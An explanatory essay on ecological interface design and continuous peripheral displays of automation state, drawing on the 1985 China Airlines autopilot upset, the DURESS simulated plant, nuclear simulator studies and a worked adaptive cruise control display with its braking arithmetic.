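# Ecological interface design and continuous peripheral displays of automation state

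## Why people lose track of automation that works silently

Ecological interface design (EID) is a method for designing the displays through which people supervise complex systems such as process plants, aircraft and cars. The designer analyses the constraints of the work, meaning the purposes, physical laws and limits that hold whatever the operator does, and draws them on the interface so that the operator can see them directly. A peripheral display conveys information through sound, touch or the edge of vision while people attend to another task. Both are meant for situations where a machine does part of the work but a person remains responsible for it and needs to know what the machine is doing without having to study it. Engineers met this problem in control rooms and cockpits, and later in cars. It also arises with AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks over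 many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

### An autopilot at the end of its range

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman illustrates the difficulty with an aviation accident in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The loss would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it had no more correction to apply. According to Norman, the crew then had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

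The crew in fact knew about the engine. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had failed and was trying to restart it, while the captain watched the airspeed fall. What they missed was the autopilot's response. It held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left, and the flight recorder preserved the sequence:

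| Time | Control wheel, turned left | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° (autopilot's maximum) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° (captain disconnects autopilot) | 64° right |

Automation state is what an automated system is doing, in which mode, toward what target, and how close it is to its operating limit. On this flight the automatic systems were holding 41,000 feet and 0.85 of the speed of sound along a programmed track. A mode is a setting that determines which target the automation works toward. When the captain turned one selector to "off", the autopilot stopped holding the altitude and held the nose angle instead, while still steering along the same track. The operating limit is the point beyond which the automation can no longer perform its task. This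 autopilot could roll the aircraft with surfaces on the wings but could not control the rudder, and it could turn the control wheel by at most 22.9°. By 10:13:10 it had used nearly nine tenths of that range, and the aircraft was still flying almost level.

Norman blamed inadequate feedback, while the NTSB blamed the captain for being preoccupied with the engine, failing to monitor his instruments and relying too much on the autopilot. The recorder data support each explanation for a different part of the sequence. Until the autopilot reached its limit, the attitude indicator (the instrument that shows bank and pitch) gave no cause for alarm, and the heading drifted by only about 4° in almost three minutes. The NTSB found that only the airspeed and the control wheel showed anyone in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse, and the wheel was outside the captain's regular scan. For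 roughly the last fifty seconds, though, the attitude indicator did show the roll to the right. The captain did not notice, even though he was staring at the airspeed indicator right next to it. More feedback of the same sort would not obviously have helped him then.

Norman objected to the lack of feedback from automation, not to automation itself. He compared handing control to the autopilot with handing it to the first officer. The flying is automatic from the captain's point of view in both cases, but a first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." He also cited a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 with no automation involved. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach, and the first officer did not realise it because this captain hardly ever answered calls anyway. Norman thought it perfectly natural that designers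 leave feedback out, because the automation does not need it. A device designed to hold the wings level meets its specification by doing so, even if it gives the crew no feedback.

### Changes that nobody commanded

Much of the information about automation state reaches people only if they look straight at it. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, argues that flight decks increasingly rely on such feedback, which forces pilots to collect data one item at a time. For example, the active mode appears as a short label on a panel called the flight mode annunciator. Pilots who are looking elsewhere when the label changes can easily miss the change, and they are most likely to be looking elsewhere when nothing they did gave them reason to expect it. Sarter notes that these uncommanded changes can come from links between systems, sensor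 readings, and instructions that the designers built in.

The automation's state may also be spread across several indicators, none of which looks wrong by itself. Norman described an airliner at 35,000 feet whose second officer was feeding all three engines from the number 2 fuel tank and saw the level in the number 3 tank dropping. Neither reading would have been unusual alone. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing and then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, the tanks were about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been silently correcting for it. Norman later took part in an informal rerun in a NASA simulator, where the second officer again overlooked the wheel despite having read the incident report. This was a single trial, but it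 suggests that forewarning may not be enough.

People also lose track of automation because nothing happens for long periods. The China Airlines crew had been airborne for almost ten hours, and for nearly all of that time their job was to watch the automatic systems. The NTSB cited research and accident statistics showing that people make poor monitors, but it stopped short of blaming boredom or fatigue for the captain's errors, since he was plainly alert to the engine and the airspeed. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman put more weight on complacency. He argued that people who supervise automation that works for hundreds or thousands of hours come to expect that it always will. Bainbridge (1983) had already pointed out that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

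Mode awareness is a person's grasp of the automation's current mode and of what the automation will do in it. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) brought together their findings on mode awareness from surveys of airline pilots, incident reports and simulator studies. The pilots' remarks, as they paraphrased them, included "What is it doing now?" and "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." In 1997, they and Billings had used the term "automation surprises" for episodes in which the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something the crew expected. Crews generally discovered their mistake from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour rather than from the displays. For instance, the aircraft might fly straight through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Discovering the mistake this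 way could leave too little time to recover.

Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and feedback about the automation's present and future behaviour is weak. They also reported that most of these breakdowns have no significant consequences because experienced crews catch them, so missed mode changes are common but only occasionally contribute to an accident. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) still counted automation surprises as a significant safety concern.

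### Alert or continuous display

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, opens with five minimum requirements for automated systems. Among them, the system should keep the user informed of its "operating mode, intent, function, and output" and should report its own failure or degradation. None of the five requires the system to show the remaining distance to a limit. The 747's autopilot was working as designed while it turned the wheel from 7° to 22.9°, so it had no failure or degradation to report.

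The two basic ways to convey that distance are a discrete alert and a continuous display. A discrete alert appears only when a threshold is crossed or an event occurs. A continuous display always shows the current value or relation, in normal operation as well as in failure.

Alerts are useful because they demand no attention while all is well, and when one sounds, nobody has to judge whether it matters. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) describes the reasoning that a display that is always on may draw drivers' attention from the road, so information should appear only when the automation fails and needs a response at once. The China Airlines accident lends this some support. An alarm set at the autopilot's maximum would have sounded at 10:13:43, when the wings were still close to level, 67 seconds before the captain took over.

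But somebody would have had to think of that alarm beforehand. Norman conceded that any competent programmer could write a check for excessive wheel deflection, or for a fuel level that falls in the wrong tank, but these checks would miss the next anomaly, in a different system. Adding an alarm for each anomaly leads to the cockpit he complained of, in which every instrument has its own single threshold and the signals are numerous and unreliable. The threshold is also hard to choose. An alarm set at the limit sounds when no margin is left, and one set well below it also sounds in situations the automation would have handled. Sarter describes a compromise, the likelihood alarm, which grades a failure as possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, it helps operators decide whether to interrupt what they are doing better than an on-or-off alarm does. It remains silent in normal operation,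 so operators learn nothing from it about what normal looks like.

That last point is the main argument for the continuous display. Seppelt and Lee make it for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead by working the throttle and, within a limited range, the brakes. A driver who can watch the system handle hundreds of ordinary situations learns what to expect from it and can recognise an unusual one before the system reaches its limit. The road alone may not give enough warning, because the gap to the car ahead often shrinks too gradually for drivers to notice at first. In a later simulator study with 48 drivers, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019), Seppelt and Lee found that drivers with continuous feedback relied on the system more appropriately than drivers with discrete warnings, and more often acted before they were forced to. They also cautioned that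 such displays place visual and cognitive demands on drivers, which depend on the sense the displays use and how complicated they are.

The control wheel of the 747 was in effect a continuous display, and it shows that such a display can go unnoticed. The wheel moved in proportion to the autopilot's effort, in front of both pilots, but nobody noticed it. Nobody at first noticed the wheel during the fuel leak either. A slow change in a familiar object may be one of the easiest things in a cockpit to overlook. A designer can use both a continuous display to show the approach to a limit and an alert for when someone must act. Making the continuous display noticeable without making it a nuisance is harder.

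### What the eye and the mind can take in cheaply

How well people keep track of automation depends partly on whether they monitor it with central or peripheral vision. Central vision covers a patch about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. People need it to read text and numbers and to see fine detail, and they can point it at only one thing at a time. Peripheral vision covers the rest of the visual field. It is poor at detail but very good at detecting movement and changes in brightness, with little or no conscious effort. A driver reads the speedometer with central vision and notices a car drifting in from the next lane with peripheral vision.

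Sarter, who has tested peripheral cues in flight simulators, adopts three requirements from Woods for signals meant to guide attention. People should be able to notice the signal while doing other work, tell from it what the interruption is about, and judge it without looking directly at it. A mode label in small letters meets none of these requirements. But under high stress and mental load, when these signals matter most, the useful field of peripheral vision narrows, an effect called tunnel vision. This effect seems to be weaker in people such as pilots, who have long practice in dividing their attention.

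People also lose track of automation because of how much thinking its display requires. In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer and safety researcher, distinguished three levels of behaviour, and the engine failure provides an example of each.

- Skill-based behaviour runs without deliberation. A pilot flying by hand keeps the wings level with small, continual movements of the wheel.
- Rule-based behaviour matches a familiar situation to a stored response. The 747 training manual had such a rule: if an engine fails with the autopilot engaged, add thrust and trim the rudder until the wheel is roughly centred.
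- Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, when no rule comes to mind. A pilot might work out that an autopilot without a rudder can only counter the dead engine by rolling left, that this makes the aircraft slip sideways, and that the added drag will cost still more airspeed.

With the autopilot engaged, the captain had nothing to do at the skill level. The NTSB thought he would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance with his hands on the controls, because he would have had to correct it himself. He did not apply the rule, which left him to reason out the problem, and that is slow and effortful for someone who is also watching the airspeed drop. A good display would let him see some of what he otherwise had to work out. Ecological interface design aims to support all three levels at once. To support reasoning, the third level,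 it uses the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system from its purposes down to its physical parts.

Any display of automation state should therefore pass three tests. It should show the right quantity, people should be able to perceive it with little effort while their eyes and thoughts are on something else, and it should lead to better action. The wheel came close to passing the first test, but nothing on it marked 22.9° as the end of the autopilot's range. It failed the second, as did the attitude indicator in the last minute. The attitude indicator also failed the third. When the captain finally looked at it, it was working correctly and showed the horizon rotating to the vertical. He checked it against the first officer's and the standby instrument, and all three agreed. The crew still concluded that the indicators had failed, and the captain's control movements most probably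 made the upset worse.

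## How ecological interface design decides what to display

Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente introduced ecological interface design in 1989 and set out its theory in 1992. They developed it for process control, where the control room is usually the operators' only view of the plant. Automatic controllers run such a plant most of the time, and operators matter most when something happens that the designers did not foresee and the procedures do not cover. Rasmussen and Vicente's method begins with the system being controlled, whereas many design methods begin with the users or their tasks.

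### What the method took from Gibson

The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people and animals directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. He called these possibilities affordances. For example, a person sees that a ledge is good to sit on without first estimating its height. In 1938, Gibson and Crooks applied a similar idea to driving with the "field of safe travel", the region ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) treats this field as an early attempt to represent the limits on a car's position and speed together.

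Operators cannot see a power plant's energy balance by looking at the plant. Control rooms traditionally had one indicator for each sensor, and operators had to combine the readings in their heads. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) illustrated the problem by comparing a ruler with a polar planimeter. A ruler measures only length, so finding the area of a triangle with one requires a formula and a calculation. A polar planimeter measures the area of any flat figure directly, and they wanted displays to work the same way. They also imagined someone tying shoelaces by typing commands to two robotic arms while watching 15 meters that give the coordinates of the laces, the arms and the shoe. The meters would show the data needed for the job, but it would be hard even to notice that a lace had broken.

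Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that the comparison with Gibson is limited. Someone looking at a real object can move closer and discover more about it. A display contains only the properties its designer put there, so its users have to trust the designer. If the tension of the lace turns out to matter and no meter shows it, users can't discover it by studying the meters more closely.

### From the plant to a list of variables

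Vicente and Rasmussen demonstrated the method on DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. Two streams of feedwater, each with a pump and three valves, can supply either reservoir. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet an externally set demand. All the controls act with a delay, and heating an empty reservoir damages it.

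The designer starts by setting the system boundary. In DURESS, the pipes, pumps, heaters and reservoirs are inside the boundary, and the people who use the water are outside it, so they appear only as a demand. The boundary also has to cover a span of time. In two aviation examples from van Paassen and colleagues, a display for avoiding high ground has to include the seconds an aircraft needs to pull up into a steady climb, while one for planning a flight path hours ahead can ignore them.

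Work domain analysis then describes the whole system inside the boundary at each of the abstraction hierarchy's five levels, using different terms for each.

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS | On the ecological display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply enough water at 40 °C and 20 °C | Demand and target temperatures, with the permitted range marked |
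| Abstract function | The laws that govern it | Mass and energy entering, stored in and leaving each reservoir | Graphics for mass, energy and temperature |
| Generalised function | The processes that take place | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water | Bars for flow and heating rates |
| Physical function | The components and their settings | Valves, pumps, heaters and reservoirs | Pointers on the valve and heater scales, on/off labels on the pumps |
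| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | Layout and connections | A diagram of the pipes |

The next step is to link the levels. For any item, the level above shows why it is there and the level below shows how it works. For example, the heater supplies heat to maintain the energy in the reservoir, which keeps the water at 40 °C. In the other direction, water enters the reservoir through either feedwater stream, and each stream relies on its pump and valves.

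The links also show side effects. Temperature is energy per unit of mass, so the temperature goal depends on both the energy and the mass in the reservoir, while the volume goal depends only on mass. An operator who gets the temperature right and then changes the volume will have to correct the temperature again, so settling the volume first is better. In an experiment by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak on a similar system, most participants discovered this strategy only after 12 trials. Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators to learn it faster if the display made the dependence visible.

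The hierarchy lists all the means available for each purpose and includes no operators or tasks. If a valve in one stream jams, an operator can see from the hierarchy that the other stream could supply both reservoirs. A task analysis, by contrast, typically identifies one sequence of actions that gets a job done, and a display built around that sequence may hinder any other.

Finally, the designer goes through the levels and lists the variables and relations that the display must show. For each DURESS reservoir, the variables are the demand, the target temperature, the inflow, the outflow, the volume, the energy coming in with the feedwater and from the heater, the energy going out, the energy stored, the flow through each pipe and the setting of each component. The relations are the mass balance, the energy balance and the equation that connects temperature T to stored energy E and volume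 V:

T = E / (V ρ c)

Here ρ is the density of water and c is its specific heat capacity, the energy needed to warm one unit of mass by one degree. Some of these quantities, such as the stored energy, have to be calculated from other readings, so a control room with one indicator per sensor would leave them out. Vicente and Rasmussen held that this list should be checked by analysis and that experiments should decide only what form the information takes. That seems too strong, since an experiment can also show that operators have no use for an item or that something they need is missing.

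### Three principles for drawing the display

The list determines what the display shows. The 1992 paper gave three principles for how to show it, one for each of Rasmussen's levels of behaviour.

To support skill-based behaviour, a display should let operators act on it directly, and its parts should be grouped the way skilled movements are. In DURESS, operators change a valve's setting by dragging the pointer on its scale with a mouse instead of typing a command.

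For rule-based behaviour, the display should consistently use one visible cue for each constraint of the work. A familiar cue misleads people when it appears without the condition it usually accompanies. If the constraint itself determines the cue, people can safely act on the cue in more situations.

To support knowledge-based behaviour, the display should represent the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy. Operators can then reason about the plant using the relevant relations on the display, without having to recall the equations.

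The principles may conflict, because a graphic that people can read at a glance might be a poor basis for working through an unfamiliar problem. In such a conflict, Vicente and Rasmussen would have favoured problem solving, since unfamiliar situations carry the greatest risk of disaster. *Ecological interface design two decades on*, a review of the method's applications since 1992, found that designers varied in how they used its two fundamental components, the hierarchy and the three levels of behaviour.

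### How a leak becomes visible

The mass balance states that the volume of water in a reservoir changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the density:

dV/dt = (Wᵢ − Wₒ) / ρ

Vicente and Rasmussen drew this equation as a funnel shape. A bar along the top shows the inflow, a bar along the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. A scale at the side shows the volume. When the inflow bar is longer than the outflow bar, the line slopes and the reservoir should be filling. When the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. The slope is an emergent feature, a visual property that several variables produce together and that people can see without reading each one.

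Suppose that 8 units of water flow in every second and 6 flow out, in units that make the density 1. The volume should rise by 2 units a second, but it rises by only 0.5. The other 1.5 units a second (8 − 6 − 0.5) are leaving the reservoir by some route other than the outlet. On the display, the slope of the line matches the difference of 2 between inflow and outflow, but the level rises at a quarter of the speed that the slope implies.

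Everything else in the plant would still look normal. The volume is rising, as the operator wants, and if the water is well mixed, the temperature would give no immediate warning because the leaking water takes its heat with it. An ordinary piping diagram of DURESS shows the valve settings but not the flows, so the operator would have to estimate the inflow before suspecting a loss. The funnel shows the mismatch before either goal is in danger. Unlike the programmed alarms that Norman criticised, it can reveal a leak even if its designers never anticipated one. Conservation of mass holds whatever has gone wrong, so any unmeasured loss of water breaks the expected relation between the slope and the level.

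The operator still has to notice the mismatch by comparing the slope of a line with the speed of a bar. A leak of 0.1 units a second would be much harder to see than one of 1.5. A faulty sensor could produce the same mismatch without a leak.

To find the cause, the operator works down the hierarchy. If the flows through the valves match their settings, water is probably escaping from the reservoir itself. If a valve is blocked, its flow bar drops to zero although the pointer shows the valve open. The operator traces an unexpected change in temperature in a similar way. A graphic between the mass and energy balances converts stored energy into temperature with a diagonal line whose slope depends on the volume. If the diagonal has moved, the operator should look at the mass balance; otherwise, the cause is in the energy balance, which shows the heat from the feedwater and the heat from the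 heater separately.

### Tests on a simulated plant and in nuclear simulators

Researchers tested the method on DURESS by comparing two displays. The physical display showed the goals, the components and their settings on a piping diagram, and the physical and functional display added flows, balances and graphics for them. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente ran the longest comparison, over six months. Their participants started up, tuned and shut down a version of the plant called DURESS II and dealt with both routine and unfamiliar faults. Each group used one display and switched to the other at the end. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that the physical and functional display led overall to faster fault detection, more accurate diagnosis and faster compensation, although individuals differed substantially.

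These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the graphics from the effect of the additional data, because the physical display lacked the flows and balances. That may not matter to someone deciding whether to replace a piping diagram, but the same data in plain numbers might have worked nearly as well.

A small simulation also differs greatly from a working plant. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of the method at Halden, Norway, in a full-scope simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. The six licensed crews all came from the plant that the simulator copies. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, and the ecological displays covered only the turbine operator's side of the plant.

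Every crew used three types of display. The traditional displays reproduced the plant's original wall panels on screens. The advanced displays kept the same diagrams but added trend graphs and some graphics that combine several variables. The ecological displays were based on a work domain analysis. The alarms were the same in all three conditions. Plant procedures covered the disturbances in only three of the six scenarios. Each scenario had a detection phase of five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then a mitigation phase of 30 to 40 minutes. An expert watched the operators and awarded points for each step of a solution written in advance.

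The ecological displays did markedly better than the other two types in only one of the four conditions, the detection phase of scenarios without procedures. In the other three, all the displays performed about equally well. This interaction between display, scenario and phase was significant (F(2,9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores after adjustment for workload. Averaged over all conditions, display type made no significant difference (p = 0.41).

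The advantage appeared only in the situation for which Rasmussen and Vicente designed the method, and it appeared before any alarm had sounded. The advanced displays also had added graphics, so graphics alone probably don't explain the benefit. The theory also predicted better performance in the mitigation phase of the same scenarios, but performance in that phase was no better. Lau and colleagues suggest that by then the operators were largely carrying out a plan they had already made, using controls that were the same on every display. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. There were six crews, so each combination of display, scenario type and phase has only six scores. Burns and colleagues analysed the same experiment for situation awareness, the operators' understanding of what is happening in the plant and what it will lead to, and presented the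 result as evidence for the method.

Anokhin and Ivkin, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, used the Leningrad nuclear plant's simulator to test an ecological display for controlling the drum-separators, 30-metre vessels that separate steam from water. If the water level in one of them strays too far, the reactor reduces power or shuts down. As in the DURESS funnel, a line connected the bar for outgoing steam to the bar for water flow and was vertical when the two flows balanced. The display also showed the level over the past three minutes, a forecast for the next three and, as the level approached an emergency limit, the time left to act.

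Six licensed operators each completed four exercises and three realistic scenarios, once with the conventional panels and once with the new display. They finished sooner with the new display in about 80% of the 42 cases and later in the rest. They first responded sooner in 92% of cases and made errors a quarter as often. However, they did the exercises with the conventional panels first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The advantage was clearest in simple exercises and less evident in the realistic scenarios, where the operators also had other work to do. Anokhin and Ivkin concluded that the display needed further logic and a pointer to guide the operator and prevent delays and overly sharp corrections.

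### Cost, complexity and human intentions

Much of the criticism of EID concerns the work it takes. Vicente's 1999 handbook describes five stages of analysis, of which work domain analysis is the first, and asking experienced operators what they want to see would take less work. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), a post by one of the method's developers, argues that interviews are useful but rarely enough, because the aim is to improve how operators think about the work, not to reproduce it. Its example is a landing display that shows pilots their aircraft's kinetic and potential energy. The idea came from engineers who had found that autopilots were more stable when they used energy as feedback, and most pilots doubted that it would help.

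*Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* (Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues, 2017) reports a later test of that display with novice pilots. Those who had it flew better at first and more consistently than a control group, but by the end of training the two groups did not differ significantly. The analysis produced something useful that interviews with pilots would probably have missed, but in this routine task the benefit was mostly faster learning. The analysis would be easier to justify where a rare fault could be disastrous.

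Another common complaint is that ecological displays look complicated. They do contain more than conventional displays, because they show both the individual readings and the relations between them. In the Halden study, however, operators reported less workload with both the advanced and the ecological displays than with the traditional ones, and Deerenberg and colleagues found no increase in mental effort. At Leningrad, operators recognised 76% of the 22 graphical elements from a still picture without any explanation. Most could not interpret a bar for the difference between feedwater and steam flow, so Anokhin and Ivkin removed it, since the line between the two flow bars already conveyed much the same information. But the participants in these studies were mostly professionals, and Vicente and Rasmussen had explicitly designed for rigorously trained operators who use the display every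 day. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who see such a display only occasionally or have to glance at it while driving.

Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, accept that their own designs, as well as other people's, have raised usability concerns, but they attribute part of the criticism to misconceptions about the method. The 2018 post describes one misconception, that EID is a visual style. EID is a way of studying the work, and the displays it leads to can look very different from one another. Borst and colleagues want to move beyond the label while keeping the general lessons about supporting "productive thinking", and they expect the adjective "ecological" to become redundant. This is a reasonable answer to people who object to a particular graphic. It is less helpful to a project manager who has to pay for the analysis, because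 a designer who drops the label still has to find out what constrains the work.

The method's most serious limitation is the kind of work it applies to. In their review *Ecological Interface Design* (2019), Bennett and Flach distinguish domains whose constraints come from physical law, such as process control, from domains that depend mainly on people's intentions, such as searching for information. They found that EID had been remarkably successful in the first kind and that researchers had largely ignored the second. The leak example suggests why. The operator can infer a loss of 1.5 units because conservation of mass determines how fast the level should rise, but no comparable law determines how many documents a search should return, and two people may want different things from the same search.

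Some designers have worked between these extremes. The 2018 post describes a display for physicians that uses published statistical models of cardiovascular risk in place of physical laws. It shows a patient's total risk and how much each value, such as blood pressure, contributes to it. A display for military commanders shows the ratio of the opposing forces. These relations are worth displaying, but they are looser than conservation laws. A patient can stay healthy despite a high estimated risk without contradicting the model, and a commander cannot tell from the force ratio what the enemy commander plans to do. An AI agent's workspace similarly combines strict limits, such as file permissions, with goals that people express in words.

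An ecological display may leave out the automation even where physics governs the process. In the realistic scenarios at Leningrad, an automatic controller initially regulated the water level and sometimes issued wrong commands. The display showed the water, steam and valves, but it gave the operators no direct sign that the commands were inadequate. To make automation state visible, the designer has to analyze the automation as part of the system and include its operating limits among the constraints, as Seppelt and Lee did with the limited braking of adaptive cruise control.

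## A worked display: how close adaptive cruise control is to its limits

A designer can state an operating limit of adaptive cruise control as a single number, the maximum deceleration it can produce. In a 2006 study, Seppelt and Lee simulated a version modelled on the system in a 2004 Mercedes-Benz. The car travels at 55 mph (89 km/h) until its radar detects a slower car ahead, then follows that car 1.5 seconds behind. The system uses the throttle and at most a third of the car's braking power, which can slow the car at up to 0.28 g (1 g is 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of a falling object). If the lead car brakes much harder than that, the gap closes and the driver has to step in.

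Drivers often misjudge what adaptive cruise control can do. In a 1995 study by Nilsson that Seppelt and Lee cite, drivers approached a stationary queue without intervening because they believed the cruise control would deal with it. Goodrich and Boer suggested changing the automation so that its limits match the point where drivers switch from following a car to actively braking for it. That point differs between drivers, so the system would need some tuning for each of them. Seppelt and Lee instead kept the existing limit and tried to make it visible to drivers.

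### Three quantities in one shape

Their analysis of the driving task produced three variables, all derived from the gap between the cars and the speed of each. These variables control a single yellow shape on a 7-inch dashboard screen.

- Time headway is the gap divided by the driver's own speed. It sets the vertical position of the shape, which sinks toward the bottom of the screen as the headway shrinks. At headways above 7 seconds the shape moves off the top.
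- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, or how long the cars would take to touch if both kept their present speeds. Its inverse (1 divided by the time to collision) sets the height of the shape.
- Closing speed is the driver's speed minus the lead car's speed. It sets the width.

Headway and time to collision measure different dangers. Two cars travelling 5 metres apart at 30 m/s will never collide if neither changes speed, so the time to collision indicates no danger. But the headway is only 0.17 seconds, which gives the following driver too little time to react if the lead car brakes.

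The inverse of time to collision is easier to draw than the time itself, because the inverse falls to zero as the two speeds become equal, while the time grows without limit. The shape's height represents the inverse, so a taller shape means less time to collision. Beyond 20 seconds, the shape stays at a fixed minimum height.

While the driver is closing on the lead car or matching its speed, the shape is a triangle pointing downward, like a yield sign. It narrows as the speeds converge. When the lead car begins to pull away, the top edge stays the same and the bottom point widens into an edge, so the triangle becomes a trapezoid. Seppelt and Lee intended the triangle to keep drivers ready to act and the trapezoid to look harmless.

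The triangle is an emergent feature, like the sloping line in the DURESS funnel. Three separate dials could show the same headway, time to collision and closing speed, but the driver would have to read all three and work out what they meant together. When a car is approaching too fast, the triangle grows in both directions at once. This resembles looming, the way an object expands in view as it gets closer.

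Dashed reference lines show the limits. One near the bottom of the screen marks a headway of about 1.5 seconds. Two more form the sides of an open triangle, and when the shape extends past them in either direction, the situation requires more than the 0.28 g of braking that the cruise control can apply. The lines never move, so the driver can see how close the shape is to the limits and how fast it is approaching them.

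The display also shows when the radar data are poor. As rain gets heavier, the shape fades from bright yellow to light grey. If the radar loses the lead car, the shape freezes, then jumps to its correct position when the signal returns.

The analysis did not require the display to be a triangle. Lee, Hoffman and colleagues point out in *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems* that designers cannot anticipate how drivers will perceive and respond to displays derived this way. They ran two experiments comparing three such displays with a traditional one.

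The shape also follows the same rules whether the cruise control is on or off, so a driver cannot tell the mode from it, and it does not show which vehicle the system is following. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers*, a study of cruise control for stop-and-go traffic, takes up Seppelt and Lee's argument for showing limits continuously but uses a display modelled on a radar screen. The premise was that this would help drivers notice when the system had detected a new vehicle.

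### Two moments on the road

Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 45 metres behind a car doing 25 m/s. A little later, the lead car has braked to 15 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 30 metres, but the driver's car has not yet slowed.

| | First moment | Second moment | On the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | 45 / 30 = 1.5 s | 30 / 30 = 1.0 s | The shape drops below the 1.5-second line |
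| Closing speed | 30 − 25 = 5 m/s | 30 − 15 = 15 m/s | The shape becomes three times as wide |
| Time to collision | 45 / 5 = 9 s | 30 / 15 = 2 s | |
| Inverse of time to collision | 0.11 per second | 0.5 per second | The shape becomes 4.5 times as tall |
| Braking needed | 0.03 g | 0.38 g | The limit is 0.28 g |

The last row is not from Seppelt and Lee. It comes from ordinary mechanics, on the assumption that the lead car holds its speed from that moment on. The steady braking that would just prevent a collision is then

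a = v² / (2d)

where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. In the first moment this is 25 / 90, or 0.28 m/s², which is only a tenth of what the cruise control can apply. (The resemblance to 0.28 g is a coincidence.) In the second it is 225 / 60, or 3.75 m/s², which is about 0.38 g and beyond the limit.

If the cruise control braked as hard as it could from the second moment, it would need 41 metres to match the lead car's speed but would have only 30. The car would hit the lead car with a speed difference of nearly 8 m/s (28 km/h). The second moment could follow the first in about 1.4 seconds if the lead car braked at 0.9 g, so a driver who waited for the gap to look alarming would have very little time left.

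The triangle shows the danger well because its area represents the braking needed. Its width represents v and its height represents v / d, so its area, which is half their product, represents v² / (2d), the same formula as for the braking. Between the two moments, both the area and the braking needed grow 13.5 times. The match is exact only if both scales are linear and start from zero, and the shape's minimum sizes make it less accurate when the danger is low. Still, a driver who reacts to a big triangle is reacting to roughly the amount of braking needed.

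The fixed lines fit the arithmetic less well, because a line drawn at one height can be right for only one closing speed. At 15 m/s, the needed braking passes 0.28 g when the time to collision falls to 2.7 seconds, but at 5 m/s it does so only at 0.9 seconds. A line set for one of these speeds will mark the 0.28 g point too early or too late at the other. Even so, a driver glancing at the dashboard may well find an approximate, fixed line more useful than an exact one that moves.

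### The simulator experiment in traffic

Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 drivers aged 25 to 40, randomly assigning each to have the display or not. Each driver made four 20-minute drives, two with manual control only and two with the cruise control available. Half the drives were in traffic and half in rain. They asked all the drivers to stay 1.5 seconds behind the lead car and paid a bonus of up to $5 for doing so precisely.

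Each drive with cruise control contained 44 failures, but a driver experienced a failure only if the system was on at the time. In traffic, the lead car braked at between 0.75 and 0.91 g for up to a second, much harder than the cruise control could. The failures grew more severe and then milder during each busy period. If the driver did nothing, the mildest failures were barely perceptible, while the worst left a headway of 0.9 seconds and a time to collision of 3.5 seconds.

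In traffic, drivers with the display had no collisions and those without it had five (p = 0.025). Drivers with the display braked about equally quickly at every level of severity, while those without it took longer as the failures became worse, even though worse failures require faster braking. This difference in pattern between the groups was significant (p = 0.017). Drivers with the display also braked in response to more of the failures, and their braking times varied less.

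The p-value makes the collision result look more certain than it is, because the test treats the five collisions as independent events and a single careless driver could have caused several of them. The reaction times at the milder levels come only from the few cautious drivers who braked at all.

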